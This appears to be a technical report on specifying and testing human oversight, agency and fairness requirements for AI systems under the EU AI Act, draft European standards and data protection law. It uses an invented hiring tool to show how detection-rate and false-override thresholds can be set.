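# Human Agency, Oversight, Diversity and Fairness as Quality Requirements for AI Systems: How They Are Specified, Built and Tested

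## What the four requirements mean and where they come from

Human agency, human oversight, diversity and fairness are four qualities that ethics guidelines, laws and technical standards require of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Human agency is the ability of people who use an AI system, or whom it affects, to make and act on their own informed choices. Human oversight means that assigned people monitor the system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. Fairness means that the system does not treat people or groups differently without justification, and diversity means that its data, design, testing and usability cover different kinds of people. In Europe, the usual wording of all four comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, adopted parts of that wording. Rules elsewhere overlap with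 the European ones. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI Act and Beyond* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada requires a live human override for the federal automated decisions with the highest stakes, such as those on parole.

Engineers encounter these qualities as lines in a specification. For example, the specification for a hiring tool that scores job applications for a recruiter might include the line "the system shall allow human oversight". A developer could satisfy this requirement with an override button that no recruiter has time to press. A tester would struggle to fail the product on it because it has no measure (a measured variable that represents the quality) and no threshold (the value at which the requirement counts as met).

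The law also requires oversight without specifying how well it must work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's article on oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". People must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, but the article doesn't specify how often they should succeed. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify a critical decision, but the article doesn't set how many mistakes they should catch.

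### Seven requirements from four principles

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, wrote the 2019 guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The summary on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The group worked out the ethical and robust parts and left the lawful part to existing law, as *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan, Mohanani and colleagues, 2023) notes.

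The group began with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system does and why. Because these principles describe duties towards people and don't mention software, the group turned them into seven requirements for a system and the organisation around it. Two of these are "human agency and oversight" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Under the other five, a system must be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, benefit society and the environment, and have someone accountable for its outcomes.

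Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, link the ethical principles to the requirements. They connect respect for autonomy mainly to human agency and oversight, fairness to non-discrimination, explicability to transparency, and prevention of harm to robustness, privacy, security and accountability. These links are a matter of interpretation. Agbese and colleagues, for example, derive human agency and oversight from both dignity and autonomy. Kowald and colleagues also list six requirements rather than the expert group's seven, treat societal and environmental well-being as background to the rest, and drop the word "diversity" from the fairness heading.

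Two of the seven headings cover all four qualities. Under "human agency and oversight", the European Commission summary says AI systems should "empower human beings, allowing them to make informed decisions" and must have proper oversight mechanisms. Under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", it rules out unfair bias and asks for systems that are "accessible to all, regardless of any disability" and that involve the relevant stakeholders throughout their life. The second heading therefore covers several separate tasks. A hiring tool might score men and women alike but have an application form that a blind applicant's screen reader cannot read, and its makers might never have spoken to an applicant.

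The guidelines were also voluntary, even though they used the word "requirements". *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, an introductory passage of the AI Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes the seven as "non-binding ethical principles" that should be carried into the design of AI models "when possible". In July 2020, the expert group published a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, to help put them into practice.

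### Agency and oversight are different things

The guidelines put agency and oversight under one heading, but Kowald and colleagues object to treating the two words as synonyms, as people sometimes do. They use "agency" for the broad idea that people should be in control, above all of the important parts of their own lives. A system that deceives or manipulates its users takes some of that control away. Oversight is narrower and means that people observe what the system does as it runs, interpret it and step in. They see oversight as one way of supporting agency.

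In the hiring example, oversight can work while applicants have almost no agency with respect to the tool. The recruiter who reviews the tool's scores is an overseer, a person assigned to carry out human oversight. Each applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the system's output is used, whether or not they ever use the system themselves. The recruiter may be well trained, have plenty of time and correct most of the bad scores, while the applicants never learn that software scored them and have no way to correct a wrong entry or dispute the result.

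A music service can give listeners agency without human oversight. Nobody at the company looks at individual recommendations, but each listener can see why a song was recommended, tell the system to forget their history, or switch recommendations off and search for themselves. However, listeners cannot detect some faults from their own accounts. For example, recommenders can favour popular content and so serve people with popular tastes better, a pattern that Kowald and colleagues mention from earlier work. A listener with unusual tastes cannot tell that others are getting better suggestions.

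Controls alone do not give people agency. A listener who does not understand what the "reset" button resets gains little from it. Kowald and colleagues therefore tie agency to AI literacy, the ability to judge an AI system critically and work with it effectively. A specification that lists only screens and buttons leaves out this ability.

The guidelines name three arrangements for oversight, explained here following Kowald and colleagues. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in individual decisions, as when a physician reviews a suggested diagnosis and decides on the treatment. A human on the loop mainly monitors the system, like a remote operator who takes over an autonomous vehicle only in an emergency. A human in command makes the higher-level decision about whether, when and how to use the system. Because these labels describe a person's role and not how well they perform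 it, a physician who approves every suggestion without reading it is still formally in the loop.

### What makes something a quality requirement

In software engineering, a functional requirement states what a system must do, such as show a score for each application and let the recruiter change it. A tester can try the feature to see whether it is there. A quality requirement, also called a non-functional requirement, states how well the system must do something, for example "during the evening peak, 95 per cent of searches in the web shop shall return within two seconds". This requirement specifies a property (speed), a measure (the share of searches that return within two seconds), a threshold (95 per cent) and the conditions under which to measure (the evening peak). Engineers keep long lists of such properties, called software quality models.

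They want numbers instead of an adjective like "fast" because two testers working separately should reach the same verdict, and a customer and a supplier should be able to settle a dispute about whether the product is finished. A team can also use the numbers to decide how much speed it can give up for a cheaper server, and to check whether a new release is worse than the old one.

Agbese and colleagues observe that development teams already treat ethical requirements as a mixture of functional and non-functional ones. "The system shall allow human oversight" is such a mixture, because it involves both the function of an override button and the quality of the oversight, meaning whether recruiters who have the button catch the bad scores. A team can measure that quality with the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch. The team also needs the false override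 rate, which is the share of correct outputs that overseers wrongly overturn, because a recruiter who overturned every score would catch every error.

Agency is harder to specify this way because nobody can directly observe whether a choice was informed and a person's own. Engineers instead measure a proxy, something observable that stands in for the quality. One possible proxy is the share of rejected applicants who dispute their score. A low share could mean that applicants consider the scores reasonable, or that they never found the form for disputing them.

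Companies seem to overlook requirements that have no established measure. Agbese and colleagues interviewed ten Finnish software executives, each from a different company, about the requirements in the 2019 guidelines. The executives handled privacy as a legal requirement, robustness and safety as risk management, and environmental well-being as part of sustainability. Human agency and oversight, and diversity and fairness, had no comparable place in their management practice. Ten people recruited through the researchers' personal contacts cannot represent an industry, and the interviews predate the AI Act. Still, the pattern is plausible, since the companies already had a department or a procedure for the requirements that the executives did manage.

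### Who has to meet the requirement

The AI Act divides the work between organisations. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the body that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. For the hiring tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer, whose recruiters act as overseers. The applicants are the affected persons, a term that appears in Article 3 without a definition.

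The software company designs the override button and decides what appears next to a score, while the employer decides how quickly a recruiter must get through applications. The detection rate depends on both organisations' decisions, so neither can guarantee it alone.

A high-risk AI system is one in a category subject to the Act's strictest design duties. Irigoyen and colleagues list hiring and credit among these categories, so the hiring tool is high-risk.

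A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Since 1985, EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, according to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are likewise "deliberately abstract", according to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of standards under the Act, and the standards are supposed to make them more prescriptive.

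In principle, an engineer could look up what "effectively overseen" means in practice in the requested standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they are being drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. By October 2026 only one had been published, covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable that its research service keeps up to date. For oversight and fairness, engineers still have to choose measures and thresholds themselves and be ready to defend them.

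### Why response time is easier

Human agency, oversight, diversity and fairness, unlike response time, are not properties of the software and the machine it runs on alone. People also don't agree on what these qualities mean, and no instrument can measure them correctly in the way a clock measures seconds.

Whether a system meets the four requirements depends on its users and setting as much as on its code. A recruiter who has half an hour for each application and one who has a minute will probably catch a hiring tool's errors at different rates, even if the tool is identical. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, may also vary with training, workload and how often the tool has been right lately. A figure that the provider obtained in a laboratory therefore may not hold at the employer's office. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI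 risks in general, which depend on the scale of use, the technology, the context and how one defines risk.

People also disagree about what the words mean. Kowald and colleagues define fairness as the absence of bias in a system's decisions that could lead to unequal treatment, so a team that starts from their definition will test outputs. The recital in the AI Act covers diverse participants, equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, so a team that starts there must also ask who took part in the design. People who look only at outputs disagree too. Some managers might want the hiring tool to recommend the same share of women as of men, while others might want it to recommend the same share of qualified women as of qualified men. If the proportion of qualified applicants differs between the sexes, a tool that picks out exactly the qualified people meets the second standard but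 not the first, and more careful measurement will not settle which standard is right.

Kowald and colleagues find established metrics for technical requirements such as robustness, but conclude that human-centred requirements need more nuanced assessment that considers ethical, legal and cultural factors. The amount of research does not seem to explain this gap, since their review draws on 21 publications about robustness and accuracy and 20 about human agency and oversight. They selected those papers for relevance, so the counts are not a good measure of the size of either field, but the similar counts do suggest that the difficulty lies in the human-centred requirements themselves.

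Part of that trouble is that there is often no correct answer to score against. Testers can compute a detection rate only if they know which outputs were wrong. In medicine a later test may reveal this, but in hiring the rejected applicant never does the job, so nobody finds out whether the low score was a mistake. Testers can partly get around this with seeded errors. These are deliberately wrong outputs, such as a score worked out from another applicant's CV, that testers place among real or realistic ones to see whether overseers catch them. This works for mistakes that everyone would recognise once they saw them. When experienced recruiters disagree about a borderline candidate, a test can measure only how often overseers agree with each other, and overseers who agree may all be wrong.

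## Reading what laws and standards ask for

Before a team chooses its own measures and thresholds, it needs to know which ones the laws and standards already set. The word "shall" is little help in finding them, because it can introduce a requirement that a tester can check quickly, such as a stop button, or one that can't be checked without a measure, such as "effective oversight".

### Four kinds of demand

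Readers can sort demands into four kinds by what would prove they have been met. An aim, such as "effective oversight", names a result but not how much of it is required, so the team has to supply the measure and the threshold. A process duty requires an organisation to do something, such as train its overseers, and the proof is a record that it did so. A required function, which engineers call a functional requirement, is something the system must do, and a tester proves it by trying it. A numerical limit gives a figure, so the team only has to measure and compare.

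One sentence often contains several kinds of requirement. "The employer shall train recruiters so that they can correct wrong scores" combines a process duty, to train recruiters, with an aim, that they can correct wrong scores. An attendance list proves that the training took place, but not that the aim was met. Teams that don't split such sentences tend to document the training without checking whether recruiters can correct the scores.

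The reader also has to note who must act and how binding the text is. In European and international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. In EU legislation, the articles create duties, while the recitals only help to interpret them. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "when technically feasible" allow a team to do less, but an auditor will probably ask why it did, so in practice the team has to write down its reasons.

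### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 14, judging by the European Commission's marked-up consolidated text. The article's duties fall mainly on the provider.

Paragraph 1 states the central aim, that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. It also includes a vague required function, "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The system must have some interface, but the paragraph doesn't specify what the interface must show.

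Paragraph 2 says that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is another aim, but it helps a tester see which errors matter. For example, the test should check whether a hiring tool marks applicants down for a career break to have children, because that affects a fundamental right, whereas overlooking a good recruit is a business problem for the employer. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is easy to foresee that some recruiters will reject everyone below a certain score without opening the applications, so the provider should plan for them as well as for careful recruiters.

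Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider has to identify the measures before the product goes on sale, and can build them into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each. This is a process duty, and the provider proves compliance by documenting its choice and the reasons for it. The software company also cannot treat the recruiters' working conditions as entirely the employer's responsibility. If oversight only works when recruiters have enough time for each application, the company has to identify that time as a measure and tell the employer.

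Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. This is an aim, and a provider could test part of it by asking recruiters which kinds of application the tool handles badly.
- Point (b) covers staying aware of automation bias. This is an aim about a state of mind.
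- Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly. It is also an aim, but "correctly" implies that there is a right answer. If a score of 80 means "more suitable than 80 per cent of past applicants" and a recruiter takes it to mean "80 per cent likely to succeed", the recruiter has misread it.
- Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. These are required functions.
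- Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or stopping it so that it halts in a safe state. This is also a required function, although the team has to work out what "safe" means for its product. For a hiring tool it could mean that unscored applications wait in a queue and that no rejection letters go out.

Awareness of automation bias, in point (b), is the hardest of the five to specify. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, finds that the duty is difficult to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers, which leaves design and context insufficiently addressed as causes of the bias. With the hiring tool, a provider could make a recruiter aware enough of automation bias to pass a quiz on it without helping the applicants, because the recruiter might still approve every score when there are two hundred applications left to review.

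Paragraph 5 contains the only number in the article. It requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. Keeping the checks separate matters as much as having two people. If each reviewer would catch 70 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If one reviewer copies the other's verdict, they will miss 30 per cent, the same as one person working alone.

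### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The table sorts the paragraphs that apply to a private employer using the hiring tool, based on the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* as of May 2026. Teams can check for later changes using the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

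| Paragraph | What the employer must do | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the provider's instructions | Process duty |
| 2 | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Process duty containing aims |
| 4 | Keep the input data it controls relevant and sufficiently representative | Aim |
| 5 | Monitor the tool, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the tool may present a risk | Process duty |
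| 6 | Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months | Numerical limit |
| 7 | Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace | Process duty |
| 9 | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to make | Process duty |
| 11 | Tell people that it uses the tool to make, or help make, decisions about them | Process duty |
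| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities | Process duty |

The terms of the staffing rule in paragraph 2 raise questions, such as what overseers must be competent to do and how the employer can tell that they are. An employer could name its recruiters as overseers, send them on a half-day course and record that they have authority to override the system. If their manager then complains whenever they fall behind, they have little authority in practice.

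Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation, in some cases within 48 hours, when they use biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search. Together, the two articles set figures for the number of reviewers, how long logs are kept and the time allowed for an authorisation, but not for how well people must oversee a system.

The provider can partly fill this gap through its instructions. Because paragraph 1 obliges the employer to follow them, an instruction such as "no recruiter should review more than a stated number of applications an hour" could make the provider's threshold binding on the employer. The employer might object that paragraph 3 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources, but that paragraph describes this as freedom to implement the oversight measures the provider indicated, so the provider seems to have the better argument. The question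 will remain unsettled until a court or an authority rules on it.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, also makes it hard to leave the aims undefined. It requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider that never decides what "effectively overseen" means has nothing to test against, so the Act seems to oblige it to set a threshold, though it can choose the number itself.

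### The draft European standard on oversight

prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, is the natural place to look for more detail, but only its contents list is freely available. The German standards institute, DIN, publishes the list clause by clause in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN released the draft itself on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October, priced from €105.20. Its British counterpart, BSI, offered a "read draft and comment" function on its page for *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so people outside the committee could read the text during the comment period. BSI says the standard is for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

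A clause title shows what a committee thought worth regulating. It doesn't show how strict the clause is, so the sorting here is provisional.

Much of the draft appears to consist of process duties. The provider would identify risk scenarios, select measures, document them and review who has which oversight task. One clause in this group, "Reaction timeframe", presumably concerns how quickly a person has to act before harm occurs, so the provider would have to work out a figure for its own product even if the standard prescribes none. The time might run until the rejection letter goes out for a hiring tool, but could be under a second for a machine on a factory floor. A separate clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The title of another clause, "Overload and conflict", suggests the committee recognised that an overseer may face too many alerts at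 once, or alerts that call for incompatible actions. Article 14 doesn't mention either problem.

The draft divides oversight measures into three categories. In the hiring example, a retrospective review could be a monthly check of a sample of rejected applications. An alert-triggered intervention could be a warning that sends an application to a recruiter when the tool cannot read part of the CV. Continuous monitoring would mean someone watching the scores as the tool produces them. These categories are more useful to an engineer than the expert group's "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command", because they specify when a person looks and what prompts them to look, details that can go straight into a design.

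Four clauses under the heading of functional requirements cover "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition". Three of these words come from Article 14, where they stand in a row and look like synonyms. In ordinary usage they differ, and the hiring tool needs something different for each:

- To disregard a score, the recruiter decides from the application alone, which is difficult if the score sits at the top of the screen in red.
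- To override it, the recruiter puts an applicant with a low score on the shortlist.
- To reverse it, the recruiter undoes something that has already happened, such as a rejection. If the tool sends its letters through the employer's email system, a reversal needs a second letter and perhaps a reopened vacancy, neither of which the tool can provide alone.

The draft goes further than the Act on automation bias, since it has a clause on testing for it as well as one on awareness. Both clauses begin on page 21, as does the next clause, so together they take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a full test method with sample sizes and pass marks. The clauses on remote biometric identification run over about three pages and include mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. Unless the final version expands the automation bias clauses, providers will probably still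 have to design the test themselves.

The clause on "Limitations on residual risk", in the part about measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, may be the most consequential. It may limit how much risk a provider can leave for the employer's staff to deal with, but that isn't clear from the title alone.

### International standards and the American framework

Other documents address similar topics without the same legal effect. ISO/IEC 42105 is an international standard in preparation on human oversight of AI systems. According to DIN's entry for *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the project began in August 2023 and the draft was open for comment until 16 February 2026. As its title indicates, the standard offers guidance, so a team can borrow ideas from it but is unlikely to find pass-or-fail requirements.

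ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, covers controllability, meaning whether someone can observe the state of an automated AI system, move it into another state, and take over control or hand it back. These are mostly required functions, so the document helps more with the stop button and the safe state than with whether the person at the button notices that something is wrong. ISO/IEC 25059, which extends the software quality models to AI, is a tool for writing requirements, and this report returns to it in that context.

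The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and consists largely of process duties under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The framework deliberately lets each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk. A company could therefore follow it with a very low detection rate, provided it measured the rate and recorded its decision to accept it.

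European providers cannot assume that an international standard can replace a harmonised one. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a candidate for the AI Act's quality management requirement and found it unsuitable. One reason was that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. Management standards typically address risks to the organisation and its objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

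### When a person counts as involved

Data protection law has dealt for longer with when a human reviewer makes a real difference. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer advises organisations to look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, for guidance on their oversight.

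Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

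Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, so an employer can't avoid the rule by having a recruiter click "confirm". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool's score might count as the decision if recruiters almost always follow it, regardless of who is responsible for deciding under the contract between the software company and the employer.

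Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Older guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains that involvement requires reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, take other factors into account and have real influence on the outcome. The guidance also advises organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

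California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

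All the tests require the reviewer to have authority to change the outcome and to consider more than the machine's recommendation. California's is the easiest to turn into a checklist. None sets a numerical threshold, though the British suggestion to count acceptances comes closest to a measure. If recruiters agree with 98 per cent of a tool's scores, they may be approving them without checking, or the tool may be right 98 per cent of the time. To find out which, a tester needs to insert known errors into the scores and see whether the recruiters catch them.

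Data protection law and the AI Act also use human involvement for different purposes. Under the GDPR, the UK Act and the Californian rules, sufficient human involvement can exempt a decision from the special rules for automated decisions. Under the AI Act, the hiring tool stays high-risk even if a conscientious recruiter makes every decision, and the employer still has to tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer therefore needs separate evidence for data protection law and for the AI Act. A working override button satisfies part of Article 14 but doesn't make a recruiter's involvement meaningful, and the tool still needs a stop function however attentive the recruiter is.

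### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law dated 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use in employment, so the earlier date applies to the hiring tool.

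Late standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed.

The one finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, now has legal effect. The standards bodies had published it by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it can therefore rely on the presumption of conformity for its quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the standard's subjects. However, a quality management system is a set of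 company procedures. A provider could have an excellent procedure for designing oversight and still ship a tool whose errors nobody catches, so the presumption doesn't extend to Article 14.

The oversight standard has several steps left. After the public enquiry, the committee works through the comments, the national members vote, and the European Commission assesses the result before deciding whether to cite it. The Commission plans to use a checklist for its assessment. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company.

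That last criterion is awkward for oversight because whether recruiters catch bad scores depends partly on their skill and time, which are matters of competence and resources. The draft has a clause on the competency of manual reviewers in biometric identification, which the committee may have to defend. More generally, a harmonised standard that follows the checklist can set detailed requirements for the override button but few for the person who should press it.

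If the standards are late again or turn out badly, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gap. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a practical guide to Article 14, based on the text of June 2024. The guide shows how one authority reads the article, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. Waiting for the final oversight standard would be risky for a team that starts work on a hiring tool now. The team can design to the Act and the draft's headings, set its own thresholds and adjust later.

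### Who should write the details

Some critics object to using product standards for AI oversight. Product standards traditionally cover matters such as the strength of a ladder, on which engineers have special knowledge. A standard on AI oversight also affects how many people may suffer a wrong decision before the system counts as unsafe. If a clause on residual risk allowed a hiring tool to be sold even though recruiters would miss a third of its discriminatory scores, the committee would in effect have decided how much discrimination is tolerable. Engineers have no special authority on that question and were not elected to decide it.

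Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on the Court of Justice's ruling in James Elliott Construction that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that people who write law should work in the open, but that a few large companies dominated the drafting and the public could not see the minutes or find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

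In a letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into product safety rules "might appear as a new challenge", but said that far more fundamental rights experts take part in the AI work than in work on other product standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that legislators set the essential requirements and the committee only supplies technical detail, which requires people who know how companies build these systems. It also said that its officials attend the meetings as observers and review each standard before it gains legal effect, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

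That last figure is hard to verify, because the results are on an internal platform and the Commission holds no official statistics on participation. The platform shows which national body appointed an expert but no other affiliation, so outsiders cannot check whether an "independent" expert also advises a large software company. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission notes that the publicly funded organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment struggle with the length and cost of standards work in general.

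The argument from review also has a gap, because the Commission can check that a standard matches the law but, by its own account, may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that does. A threshold for missed errors would seem to be technical content, and "effectively overseen" is vague enough to fit almost any threshold. The review could therefore leave the choice of threshold unexamined, even though it is the decision that matters most to applicants.

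Still, the critics' argument is stronger against closed committees than against standards themselves. Without a standard, each provider picks its own threshold in a document the public never sees, which is less open than a committee that includes trade unions and consumer groups. With common specifications, a public authority, the Commission, would choose the threshold. That better answers the complaint about legitimacy, but the Commission would need much of the same industrial expertise to write them.

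The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a position between the two sides. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of standards is meaningful. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and offered suggestions that it is free to decline. Her office publicised the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance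 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

For now, outsiders can influence a draft mainly by commenting during the public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN-CENELEC can comment, even if they are not a member of that body. The German comment period for the oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026.

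## Writing requirements that can be tested

The AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to test human oversight against thresholds, but lets the maker choose them. The hiring tool from the earlier examples, which is invented along with its figures, shows how a team might choose them. Each month the tool recommends "invite" or "reject" for 6,000 job applications, and a recruiter then makes each decision. Of these recommendations, 300 are wrong. The specification's only line on oversight is "recruiters shall be able to oversee the tool".

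### Six steps from a quality to a test

A team can turn that line into something a tester can fail in six steps.

1. Name the quality and whose it is. Here the quality is oversight, and the people who exercise it are the recruiters. A line such as "the system shall support human control" fails at this step because it could mean the recruiters' control over the tool or the applicants' control over their data.
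2. State the situation. The requirement should give the task, the workload and the training of the people involved. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, describe what can go wrong otherwise. A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease lost accuracy in Thai hospitals because about a fifth of the images there fell below the quality its developers had assumed.
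3. Choose something observable. Nobody can see whether a recruiter is paying attention, but the tool's log shows which recommendations the recruiter overturned.
4. Choose a measure. Once the testers know which recommendations were wrong, they can work out the detection rate and the false override rate from the log.
5. Set a threshold. A detection rate of at least 80 per cent means that recruiters catch at least 240 of the 300 wrong recommendations. A false override rate of at most 5 per cent means that they overturn no more than 285 of the 5,700 correct ones.
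6. Say who tests it and when. If the requirement names nobody, the software company can assume that the employer will run the test, and the employer can assume the opposite.

The fifth step usually causes the most argument. Maalej and colleagues suggest first asking which kinds of failure can occur, how often, with what consequences, and who would find them acceptable. A wrong "invite" wastes an hour of the employer's time on an interview, while a wrong "reject" may deprive an applicant of a job, so the team might want a higher detection rate for wrong rejections. If the team can't agree on an exact figure early in a project, Maalej and colleagues propose agreeing on ranges. For example, a first release might have to reach 80 to 89.9 per cent on some measure and the next release at least 90 per cent.

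For the hiring tool, the steps could produce these five requirements:

| Requirement | Measure and threshold | Who tests it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool gives a wrong recommendation, trained recruiters working at their normal pace shall overturn it | Detection rate of at least 80% | Software company before each release, employer every quarter |
| When the tool gives a correct recommendation, trained recruiters working at their normal pace shall leave it in place | False override rate of at most 5% | Software company and employer, in the same tests |
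| When a recruiter overrides a recommendation, the tool shall act only on the recruiter's decision | Correct result in all of 200 trials | Software company before each release |
| When a recruiter presses "stop", the tool shall issue no more recommendations and hold all unsent letters | Within 10 seconds in every trial | Software company before each release, employer at installation |
| After training, recruiters shall be able to explain what a recommendation means and which applications the tool handles badly | At least 90% of recruiters pass a written test | Employer after each training course |

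The requirements also need to define "wrong" so that the company and the employer can agree on what counts as a missed error. The team could call a recommendation wrong if it contradicts the written criteria for the job, such as a "reject" for someone who has every qualification in the advertisement. This definition doesn't cover borderline candidates, and the team should state that in the specification. The figures of 80 and 5 per cent are starting values, which the team should revisit after calculating how many wrong decisions they would still allow in total.

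### What the quality models supply

A team that starts from one line about oversight may forget other qualities. A software quality model partly remedies this by giving the team a standard list to compare its requirements with. The best-known models belong to SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), a family of international standards.

Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that each model in the family divides quality into characteristics and then sub-characteristics, and that separate measures give a formula for each sub-characteristic. In the "product quality" model, for instance, reliability is a characteristic and maturity is one of its sub-characteristics. Maturity is measured by the mean time between failures, which is the operating time divided by the number of failures. A second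 model, "quality in use", covers what happens when people use the product.

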